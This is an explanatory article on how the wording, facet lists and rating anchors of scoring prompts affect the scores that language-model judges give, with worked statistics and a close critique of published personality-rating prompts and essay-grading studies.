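# How rubric wording, facet lists and rating anchors affect the scores language models give

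## What a scoring prompt contains and how its scores are judged

A scoring prompt is an instruction to a language model to read a text and rate it, for example on how anxious the writer is or how good the argument is. The model is called the judge, and computer scientists call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It is much cheaper than paying people to read the texts. It also makes the wording of the prompt part of the measuring instrument, as the wording of a question is part of a survey.

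Such prompts are now used in otherwise unrelated fields. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, tested language models alongside older methods for recognising mental health problems in thousands of crisis counselling conversations and Reddit posts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses a judge for several of its measures. Ratings can also guide training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher score.

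Asking a language model to rate a text differs from giving it a personality questionnaire and recording its answers about itself. Low and colleagues reserve names such as "AI psychometrics" for giving models questionnaires. A text rating concerns something outside the judge, so other readers can rate the same text and disagree.

### The parts of the prompt

Here is an invented scoring prompt for a personality trait:

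> You are an expert psychologist. Rate the neuroticism of the person who wrote the text below. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions often and strongly. It includes anxiety, irritability and low mood. Use a scale from 1 to 5: 1 = no sign of the trait, 3 = some signs, 5 = strong and repeated signs. Answer with one number and nothing else.
>
> Text: "I checked the door four times before I left, and turned back at the corner anyway."

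The opening sentence is the role line. Neuroticism is the construct, the attribute the score is meant to measure, and a one-sentence definition follows it. Anxiety, irritability and low mood are facets, named components of the construct. The digits 1 to 5 are score labels, and the words attached to 1, 3 and 5 are verbal anchors. Levels 2 and 4 have no anchors, so the judge has to infer what they mean. The request for a single number sets the output format. The definition, facets and anchors make up the rubric.

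*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. The example prompt is holistic because it lists three facets but asks for one number. A per-facet version would ask for three numbers and then combine them. The most finely divided rubrics replace ratings of degree with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the writer describes checking something repeatedly. Rao and Callison-Burch also let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The example prompt doesn't offer that option, although one sentence about a door gives almost no evidence about irritability.

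### Traits, questionnaires and Likert's scale

Neuroticism is one of the Big Five traits, the most widely used description of personality differences. The other four are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. *A facet atlas* defines a facet as any trait narrower than one of these five broad domains but broader than a specific behavioural nuance. It notes that common inventories distinguish from 10 to 45 facets, so there is no agreed list for a prompt writer to copy.

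Psychologists usually measure the Big Five by asking people about themselves. Rammstedt and John (2007), in *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, shortened a 44-item questionnaire to ten items, the BFI-10, for surveys with very little time. Each trait has two items, one for each end of the trait. For neuroticism, one item describes a person who easily becomes nervous and unsure, and the other describes a person who stays calm under stress. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each item describes them, and the researcher reverses the score on the second item so that a higher number always means more neuroticism.

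Short questionnaires tend to be less reliable. Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2013), in *Eine kurze Skala zur Messung der fünf Dimensionen der Persönlichkeit*, gave the BFI-10 twice to 338 people in Germany, six to ten weeks apart. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.56 on average and at 0.49 for neuroticism. If we take 0.49 as the reliability of the two-item neuroticism score, classical test theory limits its correlation with any other measure to about 0.70, the square root of 0.49. Even a flawless rating of people's texts would therefore look mediocre when judged against that score.

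The answer format goes back to the American social psychologist Rensis Likert. In the design that *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales* describes, people agree or disagree with a series of statements, and the researcher reverse-scores the negatively worded ones and adds up the answers to form the scale. Many authors now call any short row of ordered levels a "Likert scale", as Rao and Callison-Burch do for the levels of a single criterion. The difference matters for scoring prompts because an odd phrase in one of ten statements affects only a tenth of the total, while a single rating from 1 to 5 has no other items to dilute the phrase's effect.

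### How the number arises

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. When a judge is about to give its rating, those tokens are the whole scoring prompt, so the role line, facets, anchors and diary entry all enter one calculation. Any word can therefore change the score, but measuring how much a particular word changes it requires an experiment.

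Suppose the example prompt leads to a probability of 0.10 for the token "2", 0.50 for "3", 0.35 for "4" and 0.05 for "5". A program can then report the most likely number, which is 3. It can draw a number at random according to the probabilities, and then it will report 4 about a third of the time. Or it can compute the expected score:

expected score = Σ s · p(s | prompt)

The sum runs over the allowed scores *s*, and p(s | prompt) is the probability of each score given the prompt. Here the sum is 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.4 + 0.25 = 3.35. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version from the evaluation method G-Eval that first rescales the probabilities of the allowed scores to add up to one, because a judge usually puts a little probability on tokens that are not scores.

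The choice of readout affects how large a prompt effect looks. If a small rewording lowers the probability of "3" to 0.42 and raises that of "4" to 0.43, the most likely number changes from 3 to 4, while the expected score rises only from 3.35 to 3.43. Probability can also move from one side of the most likely number to the other, which changes the expected score but not the reported number. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *JudgeMoE* that two judges can both answer 4 when one has nearly all its probability on 4 and the other has spread it over 3, 4 and 5.

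Expected scores usually agree with human preferences better than the most likely scores do. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four language models judge answers with known human preferences. Across models, prompt formats and datasets, the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score at identifying the preferred answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain part of the gain. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those pairs, the expected score was about 70% accurate, while a tie counts as 50%.

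When a judge writes out reasons before its score, the probabilities of the possible scores depend on those reasons too. *G-VEval* (2024) gives the full calculation, which multiplies the probability of each score given a particular set of reasons by the probability of those reasons, then adds up the results over all the reasons the model might have written. A single run covers only one set of reasons. Once those are written, the score is mostly settled and the probabilities are less spread out. For GPT-4o rating single answers on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.039 with reasons and 0.103 without.

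When a company does not release token probabilities, researchers can estimate them by running the same prompt repeatedly. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes using 20 runs. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the average of several sampled scores correlated better with human judges' scores than the single most likely score did, though the gain was often modest, for instance from 0.635 to 0.666.

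### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how well scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the day or the run. Validity is how strongly the evidence supports interpreting the scores as measures of the construct. Low and colleagues list many types of both, including parallel-forms reliability, which is how consistently two versions of a test give the same result. Their example for language models is a slight change of prompt.

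Some changes to a prompt should affect the scores, however. Adding self-consciousness to the facet list changes the construct, and a judge whose scores never responded to such an edit would be ignoring the rubric. Replacing "no sign" with "no indication" should not change the scores. Many real edits fall between these two cases, and deciding whether a shift is an error then requires an argument about the construct as well as a statistic.

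A small example shows the difference between the two properties. A panel of human readers and two judges score the same four diary entries. Judge A's scores follow the length of the entry. Judge B's scores follow the readers' but are one point lower on every entry. Each judge repeats its own scores on every run.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
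| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Five statistics describe how each judge compares with the readers:

| Statistic | Definition | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | How closely two sets of scores follow a rising straight line, from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | Pairs of texts in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, as a share of all pairs (without ties) | 0 | 1 |
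| Mean difference | Average of the judge's score minus the readers' score | 0 | −1 |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact matches beyond chance: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) | 0 | −0.23 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | Share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the texts | 0 | 0.77 |

Judge A is perfectly repeatable but worthless as a measure of neuroticism, and anyone who looked only at averages would miss this because its mean difference is zero. Judge B is excellent for ranking the writers, but anyone using it to contact every writer with a score of 4 or more would miss the second one. Its negative kappa overstates how badly it disagrees, because plain kappa counts small and large errors equally. A common weighted version, which penalises errors by the square of their size, gives 0.71.

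A model's scores can be repeatable without being valid. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models from 2024 each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. The answers all came from GPT-2, a tiny and old model, so these correlations don't show how well a strong judge would do.

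The essay grades that Sunkavalli collected clearly show Judge B's pattern. On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges correlated similarly with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000. On the English essays, the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Paraphrasing the rubric left the judges' order of strictness nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56).

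### The repeat baseline

To measure the effect of one phrase, an experimenter compares a minimal pair, two scoring prompts that differ in exactly one design element. The comparison needs a control because scores can change even when the prompt doesn't. The control is the repeat baseline, which is how often a judge gives a text the same score when the identical prompt is run again. If adding a new anchor changes the scores of 12% of texts and simply rerunning the original prompt changes 10%, the anchor has little effect.

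Baselines vary so much that one measured on a particular model and task does not transfer to another. The small models in Tiwari's study repeated themselves almost perfectly, but in *Rating Roulette* (2025) the most consistent judge on a set of chatbot answers gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times per question, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan deliberately picked closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs, so some of that figure may reflect order rather than chance.

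Much of the variation between repeated scores comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. This reduced the inconsistency in Yagubyan's tests but didn't eliminate it, because the way a company's servers process requests can still change the result. A low temperature also doesn't correct a judge's systematic bias. When Sunkavalli lowered it from 0.7 to 0, the variation between repeats fell by 38 to 100% depending on the judge, but no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

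The direction of score changes matters as well as their number. Chance differences between reruns go both up and down, so they largely cancel in an average over many texts. A wording change, however, can push scores mostly in one direction. If an anchor altered only 10% of scores but always raised them, the share of changed scores would match the 10% baseline in the example, yet the average would still rise. With few texts, even chance differences can be too large to ignore. In ten runs on 200 items per task, *MÖVE* found that the uncertainty from rerunning the judge was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking.

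## A prompt for rating personality, examined line by line

In January 2025 Jianfeng Zhu, Ruoming Jin and Karin Coifman of Kent State University published a prompt for rating the Big Five traits from an interview. It has every part described above: a role line, facets, verbal anchors and a fixed output format. The researchers tested it on interviews of about 15 minutes with 102 people, who had also filled in the BFI-10 questionnaire. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini rated the interviews, and the researchers compared the ratings with the BFI-10 scores.

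The same prompt appears in full in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team. The team applied it to Reddit posts.

### The opening and the facets

The role line is "You are an expert psychologist specializing in personality analysis." Controlled tests, discussed later, are needed to tell whether such a line changes scores. The next sentences describe the material as a person's responses to five questions and state that each response reflects different dimensions of personality. The claim about personality is an assumption, since a person asked about yesterday may only list errands. The prompt gives the judge no way to report that an answer contains no evidence about a trait.

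Maharjan and colleagues kept the phrase about five questions even though their texts were Reddit posts that answered no questions. The posts averaged about 90 words. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 766, against 527 for a small neural network trained on the posts. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 28 and 23 points. The mismatched wording may have hurt GPT-4o, but we can't tell from this comparison. The trained network also had an advantage because the researchers treated each post as an independent sample, so posts by one author could end up in both the training and the test data.

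Next come the facets. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, note that the standard inventory, the NEO PI-R, divides each trait into six. The prompt has 24 of the 30:

| Trait | Facets in the prompt | Facets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | fantasy, aesthetics, values | feelings, actions, ideas |
| Extraversion | warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, excitement-seeking | activity, positive emotions |
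| Conscientiousness | order, dutifulness, achievement striving, self-discipline, deliberation | competence |
| Agreeableness | all six | none |
| Neuroticism | all six | none |

The prompt's facet list for openness omits the NEO PI-R's "ideas" facet, which covers intellectual curiosity. This may not reduce agreement with the BFI-10, because that questionnaire's two openness items concern artistic interests and an active imagination, which correspond closely to the aesthetics and fantasy facets. For neuroticism, the prompt includes angry hostility, depression and impulsiveness, while the BFI-10 covers only nervousness and handling stress. A judge that followed the prompt faithfully would therefore give an irritable but unworried person a higher neuroticism score than the questionnaire would. Tests that change only the facet list are needed to measure how much these differences affect scores.

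### The five score levels

The prompt defines each score by how well the response aligns with the trait's facets. The BFI-10 uses the same five numbers for something else:

| Score | Meaning in the prompt | Answer on the BFI-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | very low: little to no alignment | disagree strongly |
| 2 | low: weak alignment | disagree a little |
| 3 | moderate: some alignment, but not strong | neither agree nor disagree |
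| 4 | high: strong alignment | agree a little |
| 5 | very high: exceptional alignment | agree strongly |

The prompt's scale runs from no evidence of the trait to a great deal of it, while the questionnaire's scale runs from rejecting a description to accepting it, with a neutral point in the middle. Suppose one person says in the interview that nothing ever worries her, and another talks only about repairing a bicycle. Both interviews show little or no alignment with anxiety, self-consciousness and the other facets of neuroticism, so a literal reading of the scale gives both people a 1 for that trait. But the second person may worry constantly and have had no reason to mention it. Any anchors that leave no place for missing evidence can turn silence about a trait into a low score.

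A low default is sometimes appropriate. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate features such as anxiety and anger in the daily voice diaries of 279 call centre workers. Their prompt told the model to prefer lower scores when uncertain. The scores ran from 0 for absent to 1 for dominant and described the content of one day's diary, so a diary with no anger should score zero for anger. But a trait rating describes how a person usually behaves, and one interview without anger is weak evidence about that.

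The instructions also allow decimal scores "rounded to the nearest tenth, like 3.5", an example that would also fit half points. The model gives all five scores in one reply, without explanation, beginning with conscientiousness and ending with extraversion, so the first four scores can influence the extraversion score.

### Rating ten questionnaire items first

Zhu, Jin and Coifman wrote a second prompt, here called the item prompt. With this prompt, the judge estimates the person's answer to each of the ten BFI-10 items instead of rating traits directly. The researchers then combine these estimates into trait scores using the questionnaire's usual scoring rules. This is attractive because the judge and the person answer the same questions.

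The wording undermines some of that advantage, because the item prompt defines the numbers 1 to 5 twice, once from disagreement to agreement and once from very low to very high. The two definitions lead to the same answer for an item such as "does a thorough job", but they may not for "tends to be lazy". On the agreement scale, the right answer to the laziness item for a very hard-working person is 1, which the scoring rules reverse to 5. With a 5 for thoroughness, the person's conscientiousness score is 5. But if the judge takes "very high" to mean a very high level of conscientiousness, it answers 5 to the laziness item too, which is reversed to 1, and the average falls to 3.

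Each trait in the BFI-10 has one such reversed item, so this confusion could pull the score for any trait towards the middle of the scale. The item prompt also contains one instruction to explain the scores and another to give no explanations. A judge can't follow both, and two models may resolve the conflict differently.

### What the January test found

The correlations between the models' ratings and the self-reports ranged from about −0.09 to 0.20. With 102 people, even a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.38. The test therefore gave little evidence that either model could distinguish people with more of a trait from people with less.

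GPT-4o also underestimated neuroticism by an average of 0.985, almost a full level on the five-level scale. The model may have given low scores when the interviews didn't mention signs of neuroticism, people may have kept their worries to themselves, or the model may tend to describe people favourably. The study had no condition that could separate these explanations.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman concluded that rating the BFI-10 items first gives more accurate trait scores. Their table only partly supports this. Some gaps between the average rating and the average self-report shrank with the item prompt, but GPT-4o's gap for extraversion went from −0.514 to +0.598, and GPT-4o mini's gap for conscientiousness tripled from 0.157 to 0.475. The sizes of these gaps are safer to compare than their signs, because the paper's tables don't all use the same sign convention, so a minus can mark an overestimate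 in one table and an underestimate in another.

A smaller gap would be limited evidence of accuracy. Judge A in the earlier example was worthless despite an average error of zero, and the item prompt could bring the average closer to the self-reports just by moving everyone's score up or down.

The study also can't show which part of the prompt caused the changes in scores, because the researchers changed the thing to be rated, the verbal anchors and the role line all at once between the trait prompt and the item prompt. GPT-4o's extraversion scores may have changed because "agree" replaced "alignment", rather than because questionnaire items replaced traits. Isolating the effect of the items would require keeping the role line and anchors fixed and replacing only the facet-based trait ratings with items. Testing every combination of two versions of each element would take eight prompts,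 and would also show whether, for instance, new anchors affect scores more for items than for traits.

### A larger test with different prompts

In July 2025, the same three researchers, Zhu, Jin and Coifman, published a larger study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* They collected interviews with 555 American adults, of whom 518 had complete BFI-10 scores. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and a reasoning model of the same size from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

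The new prompts had no facet lists or definitions based on alignment. In the new item prompt, 3 meant "Neutral or unclear", and the judge was to score only what the person had expressed. Missing evidence therefore leads to a score in the middle of the scale instead of at the bottom. This fixes one bias, but a person who is clearly average still gets the same score as a person about whom the interview reveals nothing. The new trait prompts had no verbal anchors, only a range from 1.0 to 5.0 in half points.

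Accuracy remained poor. The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy" with GPT-4.1 mini. The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness with the same model, and no other trait exceeded 0.15 with any model. Cohen's kappa was mostly below 0.10.

Some of the study's other statistics look better than they are. GPT-4.1 mini's root mean squared error of 0.73 for openness was the lowest of any model on any trait. But self-reported openness varied so little among these 518 people, with a standard deviation of 0.63, that giving everyone the average score would have reduced the error to 0.63.

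The researchers also sorted scores into low, moderate and high, and found that the judge was within one category of the self-report more than 70% of the time in most conditions. But a judge that always answers "moderate" is never more than one category off. In the journal version of the study, published that December as *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that one prompt led Llama to concentrate its scores in the moderate category, and that with this prompt it was within one category for 100% of people on three traits.

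Repeatability was much higher than accuracy. For 50 people, Zhu and colleagues ran the ratings three times, shuffling the order of the interview text. The intraclass correlations were 0.81 to 1.00 for the five traits and mostly 0.86 to 0.93 for the ten items, with a low of 0.61 for "has few artistic interests". These figures describe the average of three runs. A single run is less repeatable, though its trait scores are still far more repeatable than valid. For the items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single-run repeatability of about 0.67 to 0.82 in most cases and 0.34 for the worst one.

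The July study was also meant to test whether a judge does better when it reasons before scoring. It found almost no benefit, but the printed prompts hardly test this. The "zero-shot" prompt is supposed to ask for scores directly, yet it contains the same three reasoning steps as the "chain-of-thought" prompt: summarise the emotional tone, identify cues for each trait, and justify the scores. The prompts differ mainly in whether the interview comes before or after those steps.

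Text preparation may also have lowered the accuracy. In the December article, Zhu and colleagues describe using the programming library NLTK to remove "stopwords", which are very common words. NLTK's standard English list includes "I", "do" and "not", so "I do not get nervous easily" would become "get nervous easily", which is evidence for the opposite trait level.

### Accuracy in 2026

A later study of the same 518 people makes it unlikely that text preparation was the main problem. In October 2026 Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini on interviews paired with questionnaire scores, using 80% of the people for training and the rest for testing. They did this twice. The table gives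 the correlations with self-reports:

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, direct prompt | GPT-5 mini, reasoning prompt | Trained GPT-4.1 mini, run 1 | Trained GPT-4.1 mini, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

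With a prompt alone, GPT-5 mini did no better than its predecessors. But it is a small model from August 2025, so these figures don't show how well the strongest current models could do.

The shortness of the questionnaire explains only a little of why the correlations are weak. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely items agree, was 0.69 for the two conscientiousness items. By the rule that gave the earlier ceiling of 0.70, even a perfect rating could correlate with the self-reports at no more than about 0.83. Correcting GPT-5 mini's correlation of 0.16 for this raises it to 0.19.

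The trained model's advantage over prompting on conscientiousness and agreeableness may partly reflect differences between groups of participants. The 555 original participants came from five separate studies, with groups such as firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis, and the interview questions differed between studies. A model trained on these data could learn each group's average score and recognise a firefighter from the first few sentences. That would raise the correlation without any insight into individual firefighters, and a judge working from a prompt alone has no access to those averages. The advantage therefore doesn't prove that the interviews contain plenty of information about these traits that prompting fails to extract.

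A simpler method in the same paper produced a result that fits this explanation. A regression on embeddings (numerical summaries of each interview) predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people (0.58) than on all 414 (0.48). Differences between a few groups are easy to learn from a small sample. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that untuned regression settings may be partly responsible. Calculating correlations separately within each group would help to decide between the explanations.

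Other researchers have had much more success with prompts alone. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.29 (range 0.22 to 0.33) between self-reports and the ratings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to Facebook posts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Piastra and Catellani in which GPT-4 reached correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 on written texts, although the model's stated confidence did not predict its accuracy well.

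The most favourable evidence comes from diaries and recorded thoughts. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models rate people's personalities from their spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The ratings agreed with self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, including how well other people's ratings usually agree with self-ratings. Averaging across models gave the closest agreement, and the ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The comparison with human raters is indirect. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the researchers did not collect judgments from the participants' own friends or family.

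*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between model ratings and self-reports of mental illness symptoms. This is a respectable result, because earlier meta-analyses found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.45 between self-reports and reports by people such as relatives, friends or clinicians. But it leaves more than 80% of the variance in the self-reports unexplained, which is too much for decisions about an individual.

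Differences in the texts probably explain part of the gap between these results and the Kent State ones. In the December article, Zhu and colleagues describe a participant whose past week had been full of recruitment events and time with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion 4.5, while the self-report was 2.0. An interview about recent events can make a passing state look like a lasting trait, whereas diaries kept over many days give an unusual week less weight. Averaging seven models also cancels some of the errors that only one model makes.

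The reference scores also affect the results. When experts reviewed 66 apparent false alarms in the study by Jeong and colleagues, they attributed 35 to limitations of the questionnaire-based label rather than to the model. We don't know how much of the remaining difference comes from the prompts, because the studies also differ in their participants, texts and models. Running the Kent State prompts on the diaries, and the diary prompts on the Kent State interviews, would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the text.

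## Facet lists: what they name, what they omit, and how facet scores are combined

The facet list in a scoring prompt defines what the score measures, because a judge that follows it counts what is on the list and ignores the rest. The list also directs the judge to certain kinds of evidence in the text. It sets the weight of each facet too, often without the prompt writer noticing. If six facets count equally, each makes up a sixth of the score, and deleting two raises each remaining facet's share to a quarter.

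Suppose a judge rates two people from 1 to 5 on the six facets of extraversion in the NEO PI-R, and a program averages the ratings. The Kent State prompt lists only the first four facets.

| Facet | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3 | 3 |
| Gregariousness | 3 | 4 |
| Assertiveness | 2 | 4 |
| Excitement-seeking | 2 | 3 |
| Activity | 5 | 2 |
| Positive emotions | 5 | 2 |
| Average of all six | 3.33 | 3.00 |
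| Average of the first four | 2.50 | 3.50 |

Ana is cheerful and always busy but rarely takes charge, while Ben likes company and takes charge without much energy or joy. Ana scores as more extraverted when we count six facets, but Ben scores a full point higher when we count four, even though no rating changed and the judge made no mistake. Which order is right depends on what we want "extraversion" to mean.

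The effect is harder to predict when the prompt lists facets but asks for a single number. The judge has learned from its training data what people usually mean by extraversion, so it may give Ana some credit for cheerfulness even if the list leaves it out.

### Cues for only one answer

In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of naming much more evidence in a prompt. Their judges read a text and answered 1 if a Big Five trait was present and 0 if it was absent. The minimal prompt gave only the trait's name. The richer prompt added a description of the trait, a list of phrases such as "Make friends easily", and lists of adjectives.

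Four small open models (Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 4 to 8 billion parameters) received both prompts. GPT-4 received only a minimal prompt, with different wording, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of the added cues. The texts were 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays with a median length of 726 words, Facebook updates merged into one text for each of about 250 people, and 14,221 Reddit posts with a median length of 25 words. Across the five traits, there were 135 experiments in total.

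Phi-3 gave invalid answers for 80 to 85% of the essays with the minimal prompt and for none with the richer one. Llama 3.1's invalid answers on Reddit posts rose slightly with the richer prompt, from under 0.5% to about 2%. Di Cursi and colleagues discarded invalid answers before calculating accuracy, so Phi-3's accuracy on the essays was calculated from fewer than 500 essays with the minimal prompt and from all 2,467 with the richer one. A difference in its accuracy could therefore come from the essays rather than the prompt.

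Llama 3.1 answered properly for nearly every essay with both prompts, which makes its results easier to compare. The table gives its recall for each class, meaning the share of authors without the trait that it marked "absent" and the share with the trait that it marked "present".

| Trait | Absent: minimal prompt | Absent: richer prompt | Present: minimal prompt | Present: richer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
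| Openness | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Neuroticism | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The richer prompt made the judge answer "present" more often for every trait. For openness, the judge answered "present" on about 77% of the essays with the minimal prompt and 98% with the richer one, although only 52% of the authors were labelled as having the trait.

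If a judge is guessing, its two recalls add up to 1, however often it guesses "present". For openness, Llama's sum fell from 1.14 to 1.01, so the richer prompt removed nearly all of its small ability to tell the authors apart. For the other four traits, the sum changed by at most 0.04. The added cues mainly made Llama answer "present" on less evidence. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, since it fell from 0.58 to 0.52 for openness and rose from 0.52 to 0.56 for agreeableness.

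The printed prompts suggest one reason for the shift. Di Cursi and colleagues prepared phrases for both the presence and the absence of a trait, but their template inserts only the presence phrases. It includes an instruction to output 1 if the text reflects them, but no matching instruction for 0. The adjective lists cover both answers, but unevenly. Openness, for example, has 23 adjectives for presence and 5 for absence.

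The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also moved towards "present" on Agreeableness, which has 50 phrases and adjectives for presence and 45 for absence. The richer prompt also differs in its role line, its focus on the text's style rather than its content, and its instruction to use implicit cues. Adding the unused phrases for absence, and changing nothing else, would show how much their omission matters.

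Some of the cues also change what the score measures. The adjectives, which come from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's research on trait vocabulary, include "pious" and "chaste" for high conscientiousness and "nonreligious" and "practical" for low. A judge that applied them literally would score a punctual, well-organised atheist lower on conscientiousness for being nonreligious.

Pushing a model towards "present" can help when it answers "absent" too often. With the minimal prompt, Mistral mostly answered "absent" for agreeableness in the Facebook texts. With the richer prompt, it correctly classified 62% of the people without the trait and 60% of those with it, the most balanced result in the study. But this was the best of 135 experiments and covered only 250 people, so the result is probably partly luck.

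Only 13 experiments reached an F1 score of 0.5 for both "present" and "absent" answers. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a judge's answers of each kind that are correct. When half the people have the trait, random guessing scores about 0.5 for both, so even these 13 results show little skill. Larger judges may make better use of the same cues.

### One rating or several

Instead of one holistic rating, a researcher can request a score for each facet, either all in one reply or through a separate call per facet. With separate calls, the judge processes the text again each time and has no access to its other scores.

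Separate calls cost more, though often not enough to matter. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), grading 47 essays with one GPT-4.1 call each cost about $0.19. Six calls per essay would bring the total to a little over a dollar.

The main argument for scoring each facet in a separate call is the halo effect, in which one general impression affects every rating. A judge may rate the writer of a distressing diary entry high on anxiety, anger and self-consciousness, even if the entry contains evidence only of anxiety. When a judge gives all its scores in one reply, each score also becomes part of the input for the next. Separate calls remove this influence, but not that of the general impression the text creates.

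Facet scores can correlate highly without a halo effect. Anxious people, for example, do tend to be sadder than others. A better check is to compare the judge's correlations with those in human ratings of the same texts. Ideally, a different person rates each facet, so that the human scores have no halo effect either.

Halo effects reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose each of *k* facet ratings has the same error variance σ², and the errors on any two facets have a correlation of ρ. Then:

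error variance of the average = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If six facet scores have independent errors, each with variance σ², their average has an error variance of 0.17σ². If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.67σ², the same as for an average of 1.5 independent ratings.

#### Essays with one score and with six

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open models grade three large collections of student essays. "Analytic" is the term in education for giving each criterion its own score. One prompt contained only the names of the criteria and the scale, and the other contained the full rubric text. The table shows how well the strongest judge, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, agreed with human graders, measured by weighted kappa:

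| Essays | Scores per essay | Names only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (24,728 essays) | 1 overall | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS (8,487 essays) | 3 criteria | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE (6,482 essays) | 6 criteria | 0.321 | 0.235 |

Agreement is lower for the collections with more criteria, but this doesn't prove that asking for more scores makes a judge worse. The collections also differ in their students, graders and scales. Human scores vary more in ASAP 2.0 (standard deviation 1.01) than on the ELLIPSE criteria (0.58 to 0.69), and kappa tends to be lower when scores vary less. A fair test would compare asking for one score with asking for six on the same essays.

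The comparison between the two prompts is safer because it uses the same essays. The full rubric improved agreement for all five judges when they gave one overall score. When they gave several scores, it reduced agreement in seven of ten comparisons, improved it in two and left one unchanged. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with each other.

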